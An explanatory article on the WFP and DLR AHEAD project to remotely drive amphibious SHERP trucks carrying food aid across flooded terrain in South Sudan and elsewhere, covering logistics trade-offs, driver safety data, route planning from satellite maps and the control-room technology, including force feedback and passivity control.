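# Remote driving of aid trucks where there are no roads, and why a person stays in control

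## What the last leg of an aid delivery is, and what remote driving means

The last leg of an aid delivery is the stretch between the last point that ordinary lorries can reach and the people waiting for the food. Often it has no usable road. The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food aid agency, and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) are fitting out an amphibious truck to cover this stretch with nobody on board, while a person in a nearby control room stays in charge of the driving. By mid-2026, no aid operation had used the system, and WFP's drivers were still making these trips in the cab.

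Suppose lorries bring sacks of grain by road to a warehouse in South Sudan. Days of rain then flood the track to a village 30 kilometres further on. Swamp, bush and open water now lie between the warehouse and the village, and a route that was passable last month may not be passable this week. DLR scripted much the same situation for a demonstration in November 2022. DLR's *Help is on the way*, a magazine article on the project, puts the last leg at five to 50 kilometres.

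Many people depend on aid crossing that distance. According to WFP's *South Sudan* page, 7.8 million people there, over half the population, face high levels of acute food insecurity. When the vehicles cannot get through, people have to cross the swamps to fetch the food themselves, WFP driver Richard Gama says in *Meet SHERP*, an article by WFP USA, the agency's American fundraising partner.

WFP USA's *The Humanitarian Monster Truck* describes one such case in Mozambique after Cyclone Idai in 2019. Two WFP lorries set out for the flooded district of Buzi on 4 April. The first sank into the waterlogged road, the second toppled against it while trying to drive round, and a four-by-four got no further than the front of the pile-up, which now blocked the road. Two amphibious trucks then arrived on a flat-bed lorry. Before they could go on, a passenger flew a drone ahead to find where the banks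 sloped gently enough to climb and where rapids might push a vehicle towards the ocean. The trucks covered the remaining 30 kilometres, and over the next 48 hours 26 tonnes of food reached Buzi, one tonne at a time.

### The SHERP

The truck that got through to Buzi was a SHERP, a Ukrainian-made amphibious vehicle with shoulder-high tyres. It floats, and its turning tyres drive it through water like paddle wheels. On land it can climb obstacles up to one metre high, but a sheer bank stops it. According to WFP USA, it can travel 300 to 400 miles on a full tank, so fuel is unlikely to limit a 50-kilometre last leg.

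The SHERP's weakness is its small load, which WFP USA gives as up to one ton and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2023) as about one to two tonnes. The Logistics Cluster's *Transport Plan as of 30 June 2025* (2025) recommended specialised 20-tonne trucks for a convoy into Northern Jonglei, in South Sudan. A SHERP would need ten to twenty trips to carry one such truckload. Each trip sends a driver back into the same danger, which partly explains the interest in driving the vehicle remotely.

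WFP first field-tested SHERPs in 2018, two in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and three in South Sudan. By July 2023 it had about 50 of them in South Sudan. In July 2026 its drivers were using them in Sudan, South Sudan and Uganda, according to Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP. The UN mission in South Sudan also leased fifteen from WFP, with trailers, in April 2022 to try them out for peacekeeping, and had to train drivers for them.

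### How the AHEAD project began

In 2023, Bernhard Kowatsch, who heads WFP's innovation work, traced the idea of taking the driver out of the truck to the battle for Aleppo between 2012 and 2016, when aid workers struggled to get food into the besieged parts of the city. Kowatsch said in Dawn's report that airdrops were expensive and required large open spaces that were hard to find in that part of Syria.

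By the time WFP and DLR launched AHEAD (Autonomous Humanitarian Emergency Aid Devices) on 21 October 2020, the model case had become the flooding in South Sudan. DLR's *Remote-controlled access in crisis regions* (2020) says the project aimed to keep drivers away from mines, armed attacks, wild animals and disease by having an operator in a safe place complete the last and most dangerous part of the route. The change of model case matters because DLR's demonstrations in 2022 and 2024 dealt only with floods and did not test remote driving in a siege, where armed people stop trucks.

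DLR's Institute of Robotics and Mechatronics leads the work, while other DLR institutes plan the radio links and prepare maps from satellite images. WFP supplies the SHERP and assesses the development as a future user. The Bavarian Red Cross takes part because the same truck could reach people during a flood in Germany. In Bayern Innovativ's interview *Technology transfer from space to earth*, Armin Wedler, who coordinates AHEAD at DLR, explains what the companies contribute. Roboception processes images from stereo cameras, Blickfeld makes a laser scanner that measures distances, and Sensodrive builds hand controls that let the operator feel the ground.

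Wedler's team mainly works on rovers for other planets, and much of AHEAD comes from that work. Min reports in *From space rovers to hunger maps* that DLR's experience includes the MMX rover, built to explore the Martian moon Phobos. Nobody approaches a vehicle there, but a rover's operators have to cope with slow, low-bandwidth and unreliable connections, and the rover has to map unknown surroundings while working out its own position in them. The same research also left DLR's engineers wary of autonomous navigation. In a study of rover steering from Wedler's institute, Sierotowicz, Weber and colleagues wrote that autonomous navigation is often not viable within certain safety margins on rough terrain with unforeseen obstacles, but that keeping a person in the loop is also arduous when the signal arrives late.

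The aid truck's operator would sit in a shipping container, the local control centre, at the last safe place before the dangerous stretch. Staff in a distant office, the global control centre, would plan and monitor the mission using satellite and drone images. DLR has tested this arrangement in Germany, and a field trial in Uganda is due in 2028.

### Who decides about a log under water

"Remote-controlled" can describe several different ways of sharing the work between a person and software. One example is enough to show the differences. A SHERP is driving along a flooded track, and ahead of it a log lies just under the surface with a single branch showing. The truck must go over the log, go round it or stop.

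| Arrangement | How it works | Who decides about the log |
|---|---|---|
| Direct remote driving | The operator steers, accelerates and brakes through a radio link, using the truck's cameras. | The operator alone. If the operator overlooks the branch on the screen, the truck hits the log. |
| Assisted remote driving | The operator drives, while software on the truck corrects, limits or stops the motion. | The operator chooses the way. If the sensors pick up the branch, the software can brake against the operator's command. |
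| Supervised driving | Software follows a planned route. The operator watches and can take over at any moment. | The software, unless the operator notices a bad choice in time and takes over. |
| Remote assistance | A distant person answers the vehicle's requests or approves its plan, and does not steer. | The truck stops and sends an image. The person marks the log as passable or approves a way round, and the software does the driving. |
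| Full autonomy | The truck completes the trip, including unexpected events, with nobody watching and nobody to ask. | The software alone. |

Engineers say there is a "human in the loop" when a person makes the driving decisions, or can change them, while the truck is moving. Direct, assisted and supervised driving all meet this definition, but remote assistance meets it only if the person keeps watching after giving the answer.

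The border between driving and assisting is harder to see from outside than the table suggests. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) bases the distinction on where the distant person's input enters the vehicle's driving software. The software senses the surroundings, plans a path, and then acts on the steering, throttle and brakes. If the input goes straight to the acting stage, the person is driving. If it enters at the sensing or planning stage, the person is assisting and the vehicle still drives itself. The operator's equipment doesn't determine which of these is happening. For example, an operator might turn a steering wheel to show that a vehicle should pass round a shadow on the road, and the software might treat the movement purely as information about the shadow.

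Assisted remote driving is called shared control in this literature. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, describe it as direct control with a safety check, in which software tests each command against aims such as avoiding a collision and overrides any command that fails.

Remote assistance is the usual choice for robotaxis, and DLR has considered it for disasters too. *Resilience for Ground Transportation* (Schrank, Wilbrink and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when floods close the paved roads, a remote operator could guide an automated vehicle along gravel roads that lie outside its design limits. The proposal assumes a vehicle that already drives itself well and a road of some kind. According to Shi and colleagues, a remote assistant who sends a vehicle beyond its design limits has to keep watching, because the vehicle's software can no longer avoid collisions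 reliably. A swamp is outside the limits of any vehicle designed for roads, so the assistant would have to watch the whole way, and remote assistance would no longer save much human attention.

Hans and Walter reach a similar result for a lorry on ordinary roads. An assistant can help a stopped vehicle past a local problem but cannot get it across a long gap in the lane markings, whereas a remote driver can take over for any distance. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning holds regardless, because advice is of little use to software that cannot drive the ground in question. Hans and Walter also concede that remote driving needs a much steadier network than assistance does. A flooded last leg tends to lack both lane markings and such a network.

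### What "autonomous" means in the project's name

AHEAD's partners describe its vehicles as partly autonomous and remotely operated. The WFP Innovation Accelerator, the agency's unit for new technology, calls them "semi-autonomous, tele-operated vehicles". Two projects continued the work from late 2021. DLR's *Assisted teleoperation for humanitarian aid* says that one aims at "assisted teleoperation", and DLR's *AI-based Capabilities for Autonomous Vehicles in Humanitarian Operations* describes the other's SHERPs as "semi-autonomous and remotely controlled". Other descriptions suggest a truck that needs no person to operate it. The first word of AHEAD's full name is "Autonomous", and ITU News' *From roving Mars to delivering aid*, published by the UN's telecommunication agency, describes vehicles that drive and even swim "autonomously".

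The truck does only a few things by itself: it senses its surroundings, can follow a route that people have planned, and can stop. According to the original project page, DLR's *Autonomous Humanitarian Emergency Aid Devices*, an operator controls the vehicle from afar, and its sensors allow it to make an emergency stop at any time. DLR's magazine article adds that the truck halts automatically if it loses the connection to its operator, which a fully autonomous truck would have no reason to do.

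It is less clear how much of the driving the software does, because accounts of the June 2024 demonstration differ. The magazine article describes supervised driving, in which the truck moved mainly by automation along a planned route and the operator stepped in if necessary. In DLR's *AHEAD*, a press release from the time, the remote driver did more, guiding the truck along the planned route and using live data to avoid narrow passages and unexpected obstacles. WFP's page says only that a driver about 500 metres away teleoperated the truck. The truck may well have switched between these arrangements during the day. In all three accounts a person could intervene, and researchers also sat in the vehicle during test runs to monitor it.

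### Ground without structure

DLR calls the places where AHEAD is to work "unstructured". The term is easiest to explain by what roads provide to driving software. Lane markings show where a vehicle belongs, kerbs show where the drivable surface ends, and signs show local rules in shapes that a camera can recognise. Detailed digital maps give the software information about a junction before its sensors can detect it. Because other drivers mostly keep to lanes and rules, the software can also predict where they will be in two seconds. Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *UnsDrive*, argue that most self-driving research has relied on these aids, and that the resulting methods transfer poorly to places without them.

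Zeng and colleagues use the open-pit mine as their example. Haul roads there have no markings or kerbs, and they move as the digging moves. Dust blocks the sensors' view, and heaps and ramps hide large areas, which the software must treat as unknown rather than free. Zeng and colleagues built a planner that treats hidden areas this way, and it drove better in simulation than methods adapted from city streets, so a lack of structure does not by itself rule out automation.

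A mine is still more orderly than a flooded plain. It has haul roads, a company that surveys them, and traffic that follows the company's rules. Wedler says in the Bayern Innovativ interview that the last leg has no lines to recognise, sometimes no road, and sometimes no satellite positioning. The truck has to rely on its own cameras and laser scanners. The map may also be out of date about where the water is, and any people along the route are not bound by traffic rules.

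Wedler told AFP in July 2026 that the truck could be made fully autonomous, but that this would not be safe where there are no streets and hungry crowds may surround it, so a human has to stay in the loop. That judgement is about AHEAD and does not represent the view of aid agencies in general. WFP was more open to full autonomy in April 2020, when its Innovation Accelerator counted "autonomous driverless trucks" among the promising answers for dangerous areas, cited the self-driving lorries that Uber and Volvo were testing, and described its work with DLR as a blueprint for both remotely piloted and self-driving vehicles.

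## Deciding whether to send a truck with nobody on board, and planning its route

Before anyone plans a route, a logistics officer has to decide whether to send the food and how. WFP already switches between road, river, air and amphibious vehicles in South Sudan as the rains come and go, according to *Flood Vulnerability Risk Analysis* (2025), a hydrology report on the agency's warehouses there. An unoccupied SHERP would be another option, but it makes sense only where the others cannot get through, cost too much or put their crews in too much danger.

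### Lorry, boat, aircraft or drone

Lorries are the first choice wherever the ground can bear their weight. In June 2026 WFP and the Logistics Cluster were sending a convoy of 33 lorries through South Sudan with more than 200 tonnes of food and nutrition supplies and 100 tonnes of relief items, allAfrica reported. Each lorry carried about nine tonnes on average. The convoy was possibly the last before rain closed the roads.

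Much of the work therefore happens before the floods. WFP's *Annual performance report for 2025* (2026) records that more than 100,000 tonnes reached South Sudan ahead of that year's heavy rains. If food is already in a village store in May, an amphibious truck doesn't have to deliver it in August. But the stores can flood too, and people flee to places where no food was stored.

Boats carry more than any amphibious truck and cost less than aircraft. WFP USA's *WFP Airdrops Food to Prevent Catastrophe as Hunger Surges* describes the rivers as the most cost-effective way to reach large parts of Upper Nile and northern Jonglei. Fighting closed those routes from mid-April 2025, and by July, 1,500 tonnes of food were on hold until they reopened. Over all of 2025, the Logistics Cluster, which arranges shared transport for aid organisations, moved 1,946 tonnes by river and 1,052 tonnes by air in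 South Sudan.

Airdrops reach places that neither lorries nor boats can. WFP reports that one aircraft took off for Kueryang in Jonglei with 30 tonnes of food, and that over 2025 its air operations dropped 9,400 tonnes into the most isolated parts of South Sudan. WFP USA's *How Do Humanitarian Airdrops Work and When Do We Use Them?* calls airdrops a last resort, partly because they deliver much less than a convoy. In 2025 WFP put the cost of maintaining aircraft for food deliveries at 3.8 million US dollars a month.

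Flying aid in also puts crews in danger. WFP's *Update on the United Nations Humanitarian Air Service* (2026) reports that the service, which WFP manages and which mostly carries aid workers and light cargo, recorded 275 security incidents in 2025, or one every 31 and a half hours. They included gunfire at aircraft and jamming of satellite positioning.

Cargo drones put nobody on board at risk, but they have carried very little so far. WFP began its first cargo drone operation in Madagascar on 12 February 2025, carrying specialised food for malnourished children, and by the end of the year the drones had moved just over 1,100 kg. One SHERP could carry that in one or two trips, so the phrase "significant humanitarian payloads" in the same WFP update seems overstated. WFP also used cargo drones in the Nepal floods in September 2026 (WFP, *Nepal floods*). Drones suit medicines and concentrated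 foods better than a month's grain.

These figures do not give a cost per tonne for each method, but the rough order is clear, with river and road the cheapest and air the most expensive. A SHERP with a driver on board probably falls between them, since WFP USA calls air delivery "vastly more expensive" for the places that SHERPs now reach. A remotely driven SHERP would save less, because it would also need sensors, radio equipment, a control container and people to staff it. Ground transport has also become more expensive. Higher fuel prices had raised WFP's transport costs in South Sudan by 28 percent by May 2026, according to its country brief (WFP, 2026).

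The officer can also send nothing. That protects drivers but shifts the danger to the people waiting for food, who either go hungry or wade through the swamp to fetch it themselves.

### How many trips 15 tonnes takes

Suppose 1,000 people in a cut-off village each need half a kilogram of food a day for 30 days. That comes to 1,000 × 0.5 × 30 = 15,000 kg, or 15 tonnes. A SHERP needs 15 trips to deliver this if it carries one tonne at a time, or eight if it carries up to two.

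The time this takes depends on the distance, the speed and the hours available:

- hours per round trip = (2 × distance ÷ speed) + hours for loading and unloading
- trips per day = working hours ÷ hours per round trip, rounded down

At an assumed average speed of 10 km/h over land and water, one SHERP would need five hours for a round trip on a 20 km leg, including one hour for loading and unloading. It could make two trips in a ten-hour working day and finish the job in eight days at one tonne per trip, or in four days at two tonnes. If deep mud or long stretches of water halved its speed to 5 km/h, it could make only one trip a day and would need 15 days at one tonne per trip or eight days at two. At 20 km/h, it would need five days at one tonne or three days at two.

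The only delivery rate on record from a real emergency comes from Buzi, where two SHERPs with drivers on board delivered 26 tonnes in 48 hours, carrying one tonne per trip. If both had covered the full 30 km on every trip, each would have made 13 round trips and averaged about 16 km/h for two days and nights without a pause. That seems too fast for flooded ground with loading stops, so some trips were probably shorter, and it would be unwise to plan on the same rate.

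A single SHERP travelling at 10 km/h and carrying one tonne per trip could keep about 4,000 people supplied if it ran every day and never broke down. That is enough for one or a few villages, but not for a district.

| Method | Load in the figures above | What 15 tonnes would take | Who is in danger on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven lorry | About 9 tonnes | 2 lorries | Drivers and convoy crew |
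| Boat | Depends on the vessel | Often a single voyage | Boat crew |
| Airdrop | 30 tonnes | Half of one flight | Aircrew, and anyone who strays into the drop zone |
| Cargo drone | 1.1 tonnes in a whole year in Madagascar | Nearly 14 times that year's total | People underneath |
| Driven SHERP | 1 to 2 tonnes | 8 to 15 round trips | The driver, on 16 to 30 crossings |
| Remotely driven SHERP | 1 to 2 tonnes, if the added equipment takes no payload | 8 to 15 round trips | Bystanders, recovery crews, and staff at the local control centre |
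| No delivery | None | None | The people waiting for food |

An aircrew makes one flight to deliver what takes a SHERP driver up to 30 crossings of the same dangerous ground.

### How dangerous the roads are for drivers

The Aid Worker Security Database, maintained by the research group Humanitarian Outcomes, is the standard count of attacks on aid workers. The group's *Aid Worker Security Report* (2026) lists 350 aid workers killed, 322 seriously injured and 235 kidnapped in 2025, the latest full year. Road travel was the most dangerous setting, with 27 percent of all violent incidents.

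Most of those deaths had nothing to do with flooding on the last stretch of a delivery route. Gaza accounted for 186 of them, about two thirds from aerial bombardment, and Sudan for another 71. The 27 percent is a share of incidents, not deaths, and covers all aid workers in vehicles, from nurses in cars to lorry drivers.

The International Rescue Committee (2026), an aid organisation that works in both Gaza and Sudan, reports from the same database that 349 of the 350 dead were national staff. The toll appears to have fallen since then. The committee counted 84 deaths in 2026 by 19 August, and Save the Children (2026) found that attacks so far that year were at their lowest level in a decade.

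The database has no separate figure for contractors, who do much of the driving. Humanitarian Outcomes' *Aid Worker Security Database (AWSD) Codebook* (2026) explains that local contractors count as national staff. Under its rules, the data include landmine injuries but not road accidents or illness. The figures therefore leave out a driver who drowns when a truck overturns in a river, or who catches cholera at the destination, although remote driving is supposed to prevent both.

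WFP's *Security report* (2026) lists 22 deaths in 2025 among its staff, their dependants, partner organisations and contractors. Fourteen of the dead were contractors, up from six the year before, and nine of them died in armed attacks. WFP suggests that the risk may have shifted from its personnel to contractors. It relies more on contractors for the last stretch of deliveries in South Sudan and Ethiopia, while its own staff make more of those deliveries in Colombia.

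This weakens the link between the casualty figures and AHEAD. At least some of the SHERP drivers in South Sudan are WFP employees, whereas contractors are dying in the greatest numbers, and many of them drive ordinary lorries. WFP had more than 4,300 trucks on the road on an average day in 2025, and about 50 SHERPs in South Sudan in 2023. Even if every SHERP ran without a driver, nearly all of WFP's driving would be unchanged.

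### The strike in South Kordofan

An attack in Sudan illustrates the difference. Early on 3 October 2026, an air strike hit two contracted trucks carrying WFP food from Dilling to Kadugli, in South Kordofan, and killed one of the drivers. allAfrica's *WFP Strongly Condemns Attack on Trucks in South Kordofan, Killing One Driver* (2026), a reprint of WFP's statement, says the trucks bore clear humanitarian markings. A day earlier, a WFP truck had struck an explosive device in Dilling after delivering food.

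On 3 September WFP had already condemned another aerial attack on food trucks in the same state. An attack in North Kordofan in December 2025 was the sixth major attack on WFP's trucks and facilities in Sudan within a year, and at least eight aid workers and partners had died, according to Radio Dabanga's *WFP Convoy Attacked in North Kordofan*. Drones are part of the reason for these repeated attacks. WFP's *Steering through danger* reports that drones endangered its operations in seven countries in 2025, up from three in 2024, and that strikes on humanitarian vehicles near Ukraine's front line have risen sharply over the past year.

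Driving the truck remotely would have saved the driver who died on 3 October. AHEAD could not have done this, because Dilling and Kadugli are more than 100 km apart and the project is designed for last legs of up to 50 km. Replacing two nine-tonne lorries with a SHERP would also have taken nine to 18 trips, all exposed to the same danger from the air. The explosive device in Dilling is closer to what the project could help with, because AHEAD was set up partly to avoid mines and bombs on short stretches of track near the destination.

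### What an empty cab removes and what it leaves

Sending a truck with nobody on board protects its driver from mines, crashes and drowning, although a mine can still destroy the truck. Attackers also cannot shoot or abduct the driver on the road. Armed groups and criminals abducted 14 WFP contractors in 2025. The driver cannot carry disease into or out of the village, but this benefit shrinks if staff have to travel there separately to hand out the food.

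Taking the driver off a truck does nothing to deter thieves, and may make robbery easier because nobody on board can talk to the people at a roadblock. WFP lost an estimated 67,409 tonnes of food to security incidents in 2025, the first year it measured such losses. That would have fed about 369,000 people for a year at half a kilogram a day. Crime made up more than half of the 1,789 safety and security incidents that WFP recorded. The SHERP's small load is an advantage here, because thieves would get one or two tonnes instead of nine.

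People near the truck also remain in danger. A remote operator depends on what the cameras show and can't lean out to look beside the wheels, as a driver in the cab can. The danger is most serious where a crowd gathers at the destination.

The hardest danger to remove is that of a truck getting stuck. A driver on board can sometimes dig it out or attach a winch cable to a tree. If an unoccupied SHERP bogs down halfway along a 20 km leg, somebody has to travel 10 km to reach it, perhaps across ground that was judged too dangerous for a driver. If, for illustration, one trip in 20 ended this way, the chance of at least one recovery would be 34 percent over eight trips and 54 percent over 15 (1 − 0.95¹⁵). Even a fairly reliable truck could therefore need rescuing during a single month's delivery.

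Remote driving can still be the safer choice under these assumptions. One recovery party making one journey is exposed to less danger than a driver making 30 crossings, provided that the party is small and can wait for better conditions. The officer should decide beforehand whether WFP would abandon the truck and its cargo if the site were too dangerous to visit. Otherwise, a mechanic may be sent into the danger that the driver was spared.

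An empty cab may also make people bolder. An officer who would never send a driver down a track may send an unoccupied truck because only a tonne of grain seems to be at stake. That reasoning holds only if there are no people on the route and nobody will go in to fetch the truck.

### Planning the route from a distant office

Once the officer has chosen a remotely driven truck, staff in the global control centre plan its route. They would also evaluate each mission afterwards. DLR's *Global Mission Operation Center (GMOC) for AHEAD demonstration at ZKI* (2022) suggests that the centre could one day be based at WFP's headquarters.

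DLR first demonstrated the arrangement on 9 November 2022 at its site in Oberpfaffenhofen, near Munich. Planners worked out a possible route on a flat map in a web browser, which combined satellite data, recent drone images and terrain models of the test site. The system automatically sent the route to the local control centre, and the truck's position appeared on the map almost at once. DLR's *MaiSHU* describes a follow-up project that set out to build a three-dimensional picture with a dashboard.

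DLR tried the improved version in northern Bavaria in June 2024. *Enhancing Situational Awareness in Emergency Response* (Halbgewachs, Angermann and Lechner, 2025) gives the fullest account of its map layers. Planners used a series of satellite images to see how the area had changed, overlaid simulated floods, and added detailed photographs from a DLR aircraft and drones. The team built 3D terrain models from these images. The planners then chose a route based on slope, surface type and radio coverage, and deliberately ran one section through a river.

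Each layer is used to answer a different question and goes out of date at a different rate. The times in the table are estimates based on how quickly the conditions shown in each layer change, and do not come from DLR.

| Map layer | What the planner learns from it | How long it stays reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 3D terrain and slope | Where a bank may be gentle enough to climb | Months or years, but only days where a flood is cutting the bank away |
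| Satellite time series | Whether water is spreading or draining, and which tracks reappear | Days to weeks |
| Flood mask | Where water lay when the satellite passed | Hours to days |
| Aerial photographs and surface type | Buildings, bridges, vegetation and soft ground | Months for buildings, hours for soft ground after rain |
| Drone images | The present state of banks and crossings, fresh debris, people on the route | Hours for water, minutes for people |

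A flood mask is a map that marks each small square of ground as flooded or dry. Flooded squares are closed to a lorry, but a SHERP can float across them, so its route depends more on where it can enter the water, where it can climb out, and how strong the current is in between. The mask shows the edge of the water but not its depth or current.

*Flood Vulnerability Risk Analysis* shows one way to derive such a map from Landsat satellite images. It uses the land surface water index, which compares how strongly the ground reflects near-infrared light (N) and short-wave infrared light (S):

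LSWI = (N − S) ÷ (N + S)

Water absorbs short-wave infrared light strongly, so wet ground scores higher than dry ground. Lush vegetation also holds water and can score high, which makes a flooded track harder to tell from a green field. Clouds also block Landsat's view of the ground, and most of South Sudan gets more than 80 percent of its yearly rain between June and September, when planners most need the images.

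The same analysis shows why a series of images is better than a single one. It put 61 percent of WFP's warehouses in South Sudan at medium to high risk of flooding in 2022, 33 percent in 2023 and 45.8 percent in 2024. The warehouse at Akobo went from very low risk in 2022 to high risk in both following years. A truck getting through last season is therefore weak evidence that the same route is passable this season. A dry warehouse is also weak evidence that the route to it is passable. The analysis rated the Bentiu warehouse at low or very low risk in all three years, although floodwater has permanently covered entire communities in the area and dykes have helped to protect the warehouses.

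The calculated slope depends heavily on how detailed the terrain model is. Many global models divide the ground into squares 30 metres across. A sheer bank 1.5 metres high would stop a SHERP, which can climb about one metre, but a model that spreads the rise over 30 metres shows a gentle five percent slope. Planners can use such a model to rule out steep valleys, but they need one built from drone or aerial photographs to choose where the truck leaves the water.

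The floods on the map in the 2024 exercise were simulated, so the exercise did not test the hardest part of this work, which is finding the real edge of rising water under cloud. DLR also had its own aircraft to photograph the site, which a WFP office in Jonglei may not have. The exercise did show that planners could combine the layers, send a usable route to the local centre and follow the truck along it. Operators there could then adjust the route as they drove, using the truck's live position and photographs from people in the field.

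### When the map is too old, and when to cancel

One good plan is not enough for the delivery in the tonnage example, which takes eight days at 10 km/h and one tonne per trip. Rain on the third day can raise the river, move the water's edge by hundreds of metres on flat ground and soften the track the truck has churned up. The flood mask and the drone images will then be out of date, though the terrain model will still be sound.

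Planners would therefore need new drone images at least every morning, after heavy rain, and before any water crossing the truck has not used that day. In Buzi, a passenger flew the drone, but when nobody is on board, someone has to fly it from the local centre or another safe place, so the drone's range limits how far ahead the team can check the route.

Some findings should stop a trip altogether. The following conditions are inferred from the dangers above and are not a published WFP or DLR procedure:

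- The authorities or armed groups along the route have not agreed to the passage. WFP traced most of its disrupted deliveries in 2025 to restrictions by local authorities or miscommunication with them, and an empty cab solves neither problem.
- Fighting or air strikes have reached the route or the local control centre. After the killing of a contractor in Nasir, WFP suspended some of its activities in South Sudan and moved food by river, according to Eye Radio's *WFP scales up food aid in Jonglei amid conflict, hunger*.
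- The team has no images of a water crossing from after the last heavy rain, or the images show a sheer bank or a fast current.
- The planned route has a gap in radio coverage that the team cannot avoid or bridge.
- Nobody trustworthy is at the destination to keep people back and receive the food.
- The team has no safe way to recover a stuck truck and no permission to abandon it.

Cancelling a trip usually means a delay. WFP reviewed how 338 security incidents in 2025 affected its operations and found that 45 percent caused delays, 32 percent caused a temporary suspension, and only about five percent forced it to cancel an activity entirely. A village with a week's food left can wait two days for the river to fall, but if it has no food, the officer has to weigh that delay against an expensive airdrop.

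## Setting up the control room and dividing the driving between person and software

Once the officer has decided to send the truck and the planners have chosen its route, a team in the local control centre takes charge of the driving. The team works inside a container nearly seven metres long, watching live pictures from the truck. One member, the operator, sits at a set of driving controls.

### Controls, cameras and a drone

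The controls resemble those in a cab. DLR's magazine article lists levers for steering and changing gear, foot pedals for the brake and clutch, and switches for the lights and horn. The horn matters more than it would on a road, because nobody on board can shout a warning to someone near the wheels.

The operator sees only what the truck's sensors pick up. Stereo cameras take two pictures from slightly different positions, and software works out distances from the differences between them. A lidar, or laser scanner, sends pulses of light and measures how long each takes to return. DLR's *KI4HE* project aimed to combine the camera images with satellite positioning and a motion sensor, which measures tilt and acceleration. The truck continuously sends its position and a 360-degree view of its surroundings to the container.

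A drone can also land on the truck's roof. The KI4HE project planned to use drone pictures to show the operator the truck from outside. That would partly make up for the operator being unable to lean out of the cab, for example to check a wheel close to the edge of a bank. But somebody has to fly or supervise the drone while the operator drives.

### From hand to wheel and from camera to eye

Suppose the truck is approaching a tree on its right and the operator wants to turn left. DLR's accounts name the main parts of the system but not every step, so this sequence is partly inferred from how remote driving usually works:

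1. The operator pulls the left lever, and a sensor measures how far it has moved.
2. A computer in the container turns this measurement into a steering command and sends it over the radio link.
3. The truck's computer receives the command. In assisted remote driving, it also compares the command with the obstacles that the sensors have picked up, and may weaken or block it.
4. Motors on the truck move its own steering controls. The wheels on the left slow down and the truck turns left. (A SHERP steers by slowing the wheels on one side, as a tank does with its tracks.)

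The truck sends video of the tree back to the control room. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) describes how a prototype road vehicle does this. Several cameras film the surroundings, and WebRTC, which many browser video calls use, streams the video over a 5G mobile network. A computer in the control room shows it on three monitors. The monitors respond within a thousandth of a second, so nearly all the delay comes from the other steps. AHEAD can't count on 5G in a swamp, so it also uses local radio and satellite links.

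Because video and commands take time to transmit, the operator sees where the truck was a moment earlier, and the truck has moved further by the time a command reaches it. At 10 km/h, it travels almost three metres for every second of this combined delay.

The prototype also sends sound to the operator's headphones. DLR's accounts of AHEAD do not mention sound, but a microphone would be cheap and useful, because a driver can often hear the wheels spinning before seeing that the truck has stopped moving forward. In experiments with remote road driving, Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues found that sound and vibration improved drivers' sense of speed.

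### What the operator feels through the levers

AHEAD's operator uses levers with force feedback, which means that motors in the levers push back against the hand when the truck crosses rough ground. This lets the operator feel a rut that a driver in the cab would feel through the seat and the controls.

DLR's earlier work on planetary rovers used force feedback for something else as well, which was to warn the operator about obstacles before the rover touched them. Sierotowicz, Weber and colleagues, in *Investigating the influence of haptic feedback in rover navigation with communication delay*, explain how the software calculates this "fictitious" force. The rover's cameras produce a danger map, a grid in which each square counts as 1 if it contains an obstacle and 0 if it does not. The software marks out one area to the left and one to the right of the path that the joystick is currently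 commanding, and adds up the squares in each:

- F(left) is proportional to the number of obstacle squares in the left area
- F(right) is proportional to the number of obstacle squares in the right area
- F(back) = F(left) + F(right)

Each obstacle square pushes the joystick toward the opposite side and back against the forward command. Six squares on the left and two on the right push it to the right with a strength of four units and back with a strength of eight. The operator can still push through the resistance.

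Cameras show slopes poorly. In *Extended Predictive Model-Mediated Teleoperation of Mobile Robots through Multilateral Control*, Panzirsch, Singh and colleagues therefore added a joystick force that lets the operator feel how far the rover is tilting. When the rover pointed downhill towards an obstacle, the tilt force pulled the joystick forward while the obstacle force pushed it back, so the engineers made the strongest obstacle force twice as large as the strongest tilt force. A tilt force would be useful in a SHERP climbing out of a river, but the only feedback DLR describes for AHEAD's levers is the feel of the terrain.

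### Why delay can make a lever shake

Force feedback creates a loop in which the operator moves the lever, a returning force moves it again, and its new position becomes the next command. Without delay, the loop can behave like a spring, which returns no more energy than was put into it. If the force arrives late, it no longer fits the lever's position, and the loop can return more energy than it received. The lever then swings further than the operator intended, which sends a larger command and brings back a larger force. The lever may start to shake, making the truck weave.

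For example, suppose the software simulates a spring that pushes back with one newton for every centimetre the lever moves. The operator pushes the lever 10 cm forward in one second and lets it come back in the next second, at a steady speed both ways. The force arrives 0.2 seconds late. On the way forward, the operator feels the force for a position about two centimetres behind the lever, so the lever is too easy to push. For most of the way back, the force belongs to a position further forward, so the lever pushes too hard. Multiplying force by distance gives the energy:

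| | No delay | 0.2 seconds' delay |
|---|---|---|
| Energy the operator puts in on the way forward | 0.50 joules | 0.32 joules |
| Energy the lever gives out on the way back | 0.50 joules | 0.66 joules |
| Excess | None | 0.34 joules |

Passivity control removes this excess. It relies on a condition that the loop must meet at every moment:

E(t) = E(0) + ∫ (P_in − P_out) dt ≥ 0

E is the energy in the account, P_in is the power flowing in from the operator, and P_out is the power flowing back out. Power is force multiplied by speed. Engineers call a system that meets this condition passive, and they can prove that passive parts remain stable when connected. The proof assumes that the operator and the ground also behave passively.

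The controller keeps a running account of the energy. When the lever is about to give out more than the account holds, the controller adds just enough damping, a resistance that grows with speed, to absorb the difference. In the example, the account holds 0.32 joules when the lever starts back, and runs out about 0.35 seconds later. Just before then, the lever pushes with 8.5 newtons at 0.1 metres per second, which is 0.85 watts. If 0.0004 joules remain and the controller works in steps of a thousandth of a second, the lever may give out no more than 0.4 watts during the next step. The controller has to remove the other 0.45 watts:

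- damping = excess power ÷ speed² = 0.45 ÷ 0.1² = 45 newton-seconds per metre
- force removed = damping × speed = 45 × 0.1 = 4.5 newtons

The operator feels 4 newtons instead of 8.5, and the account is then empty. The lever doesn't push for the rest of the way back.

Panzirsch and colleagues tested this kind of control on a DLR rover with simulated round-trip delays of 400 and 800 milliseconds. The energy account never fell below zero, and the speed and force signals did not oscillate at 400 milliseconds.

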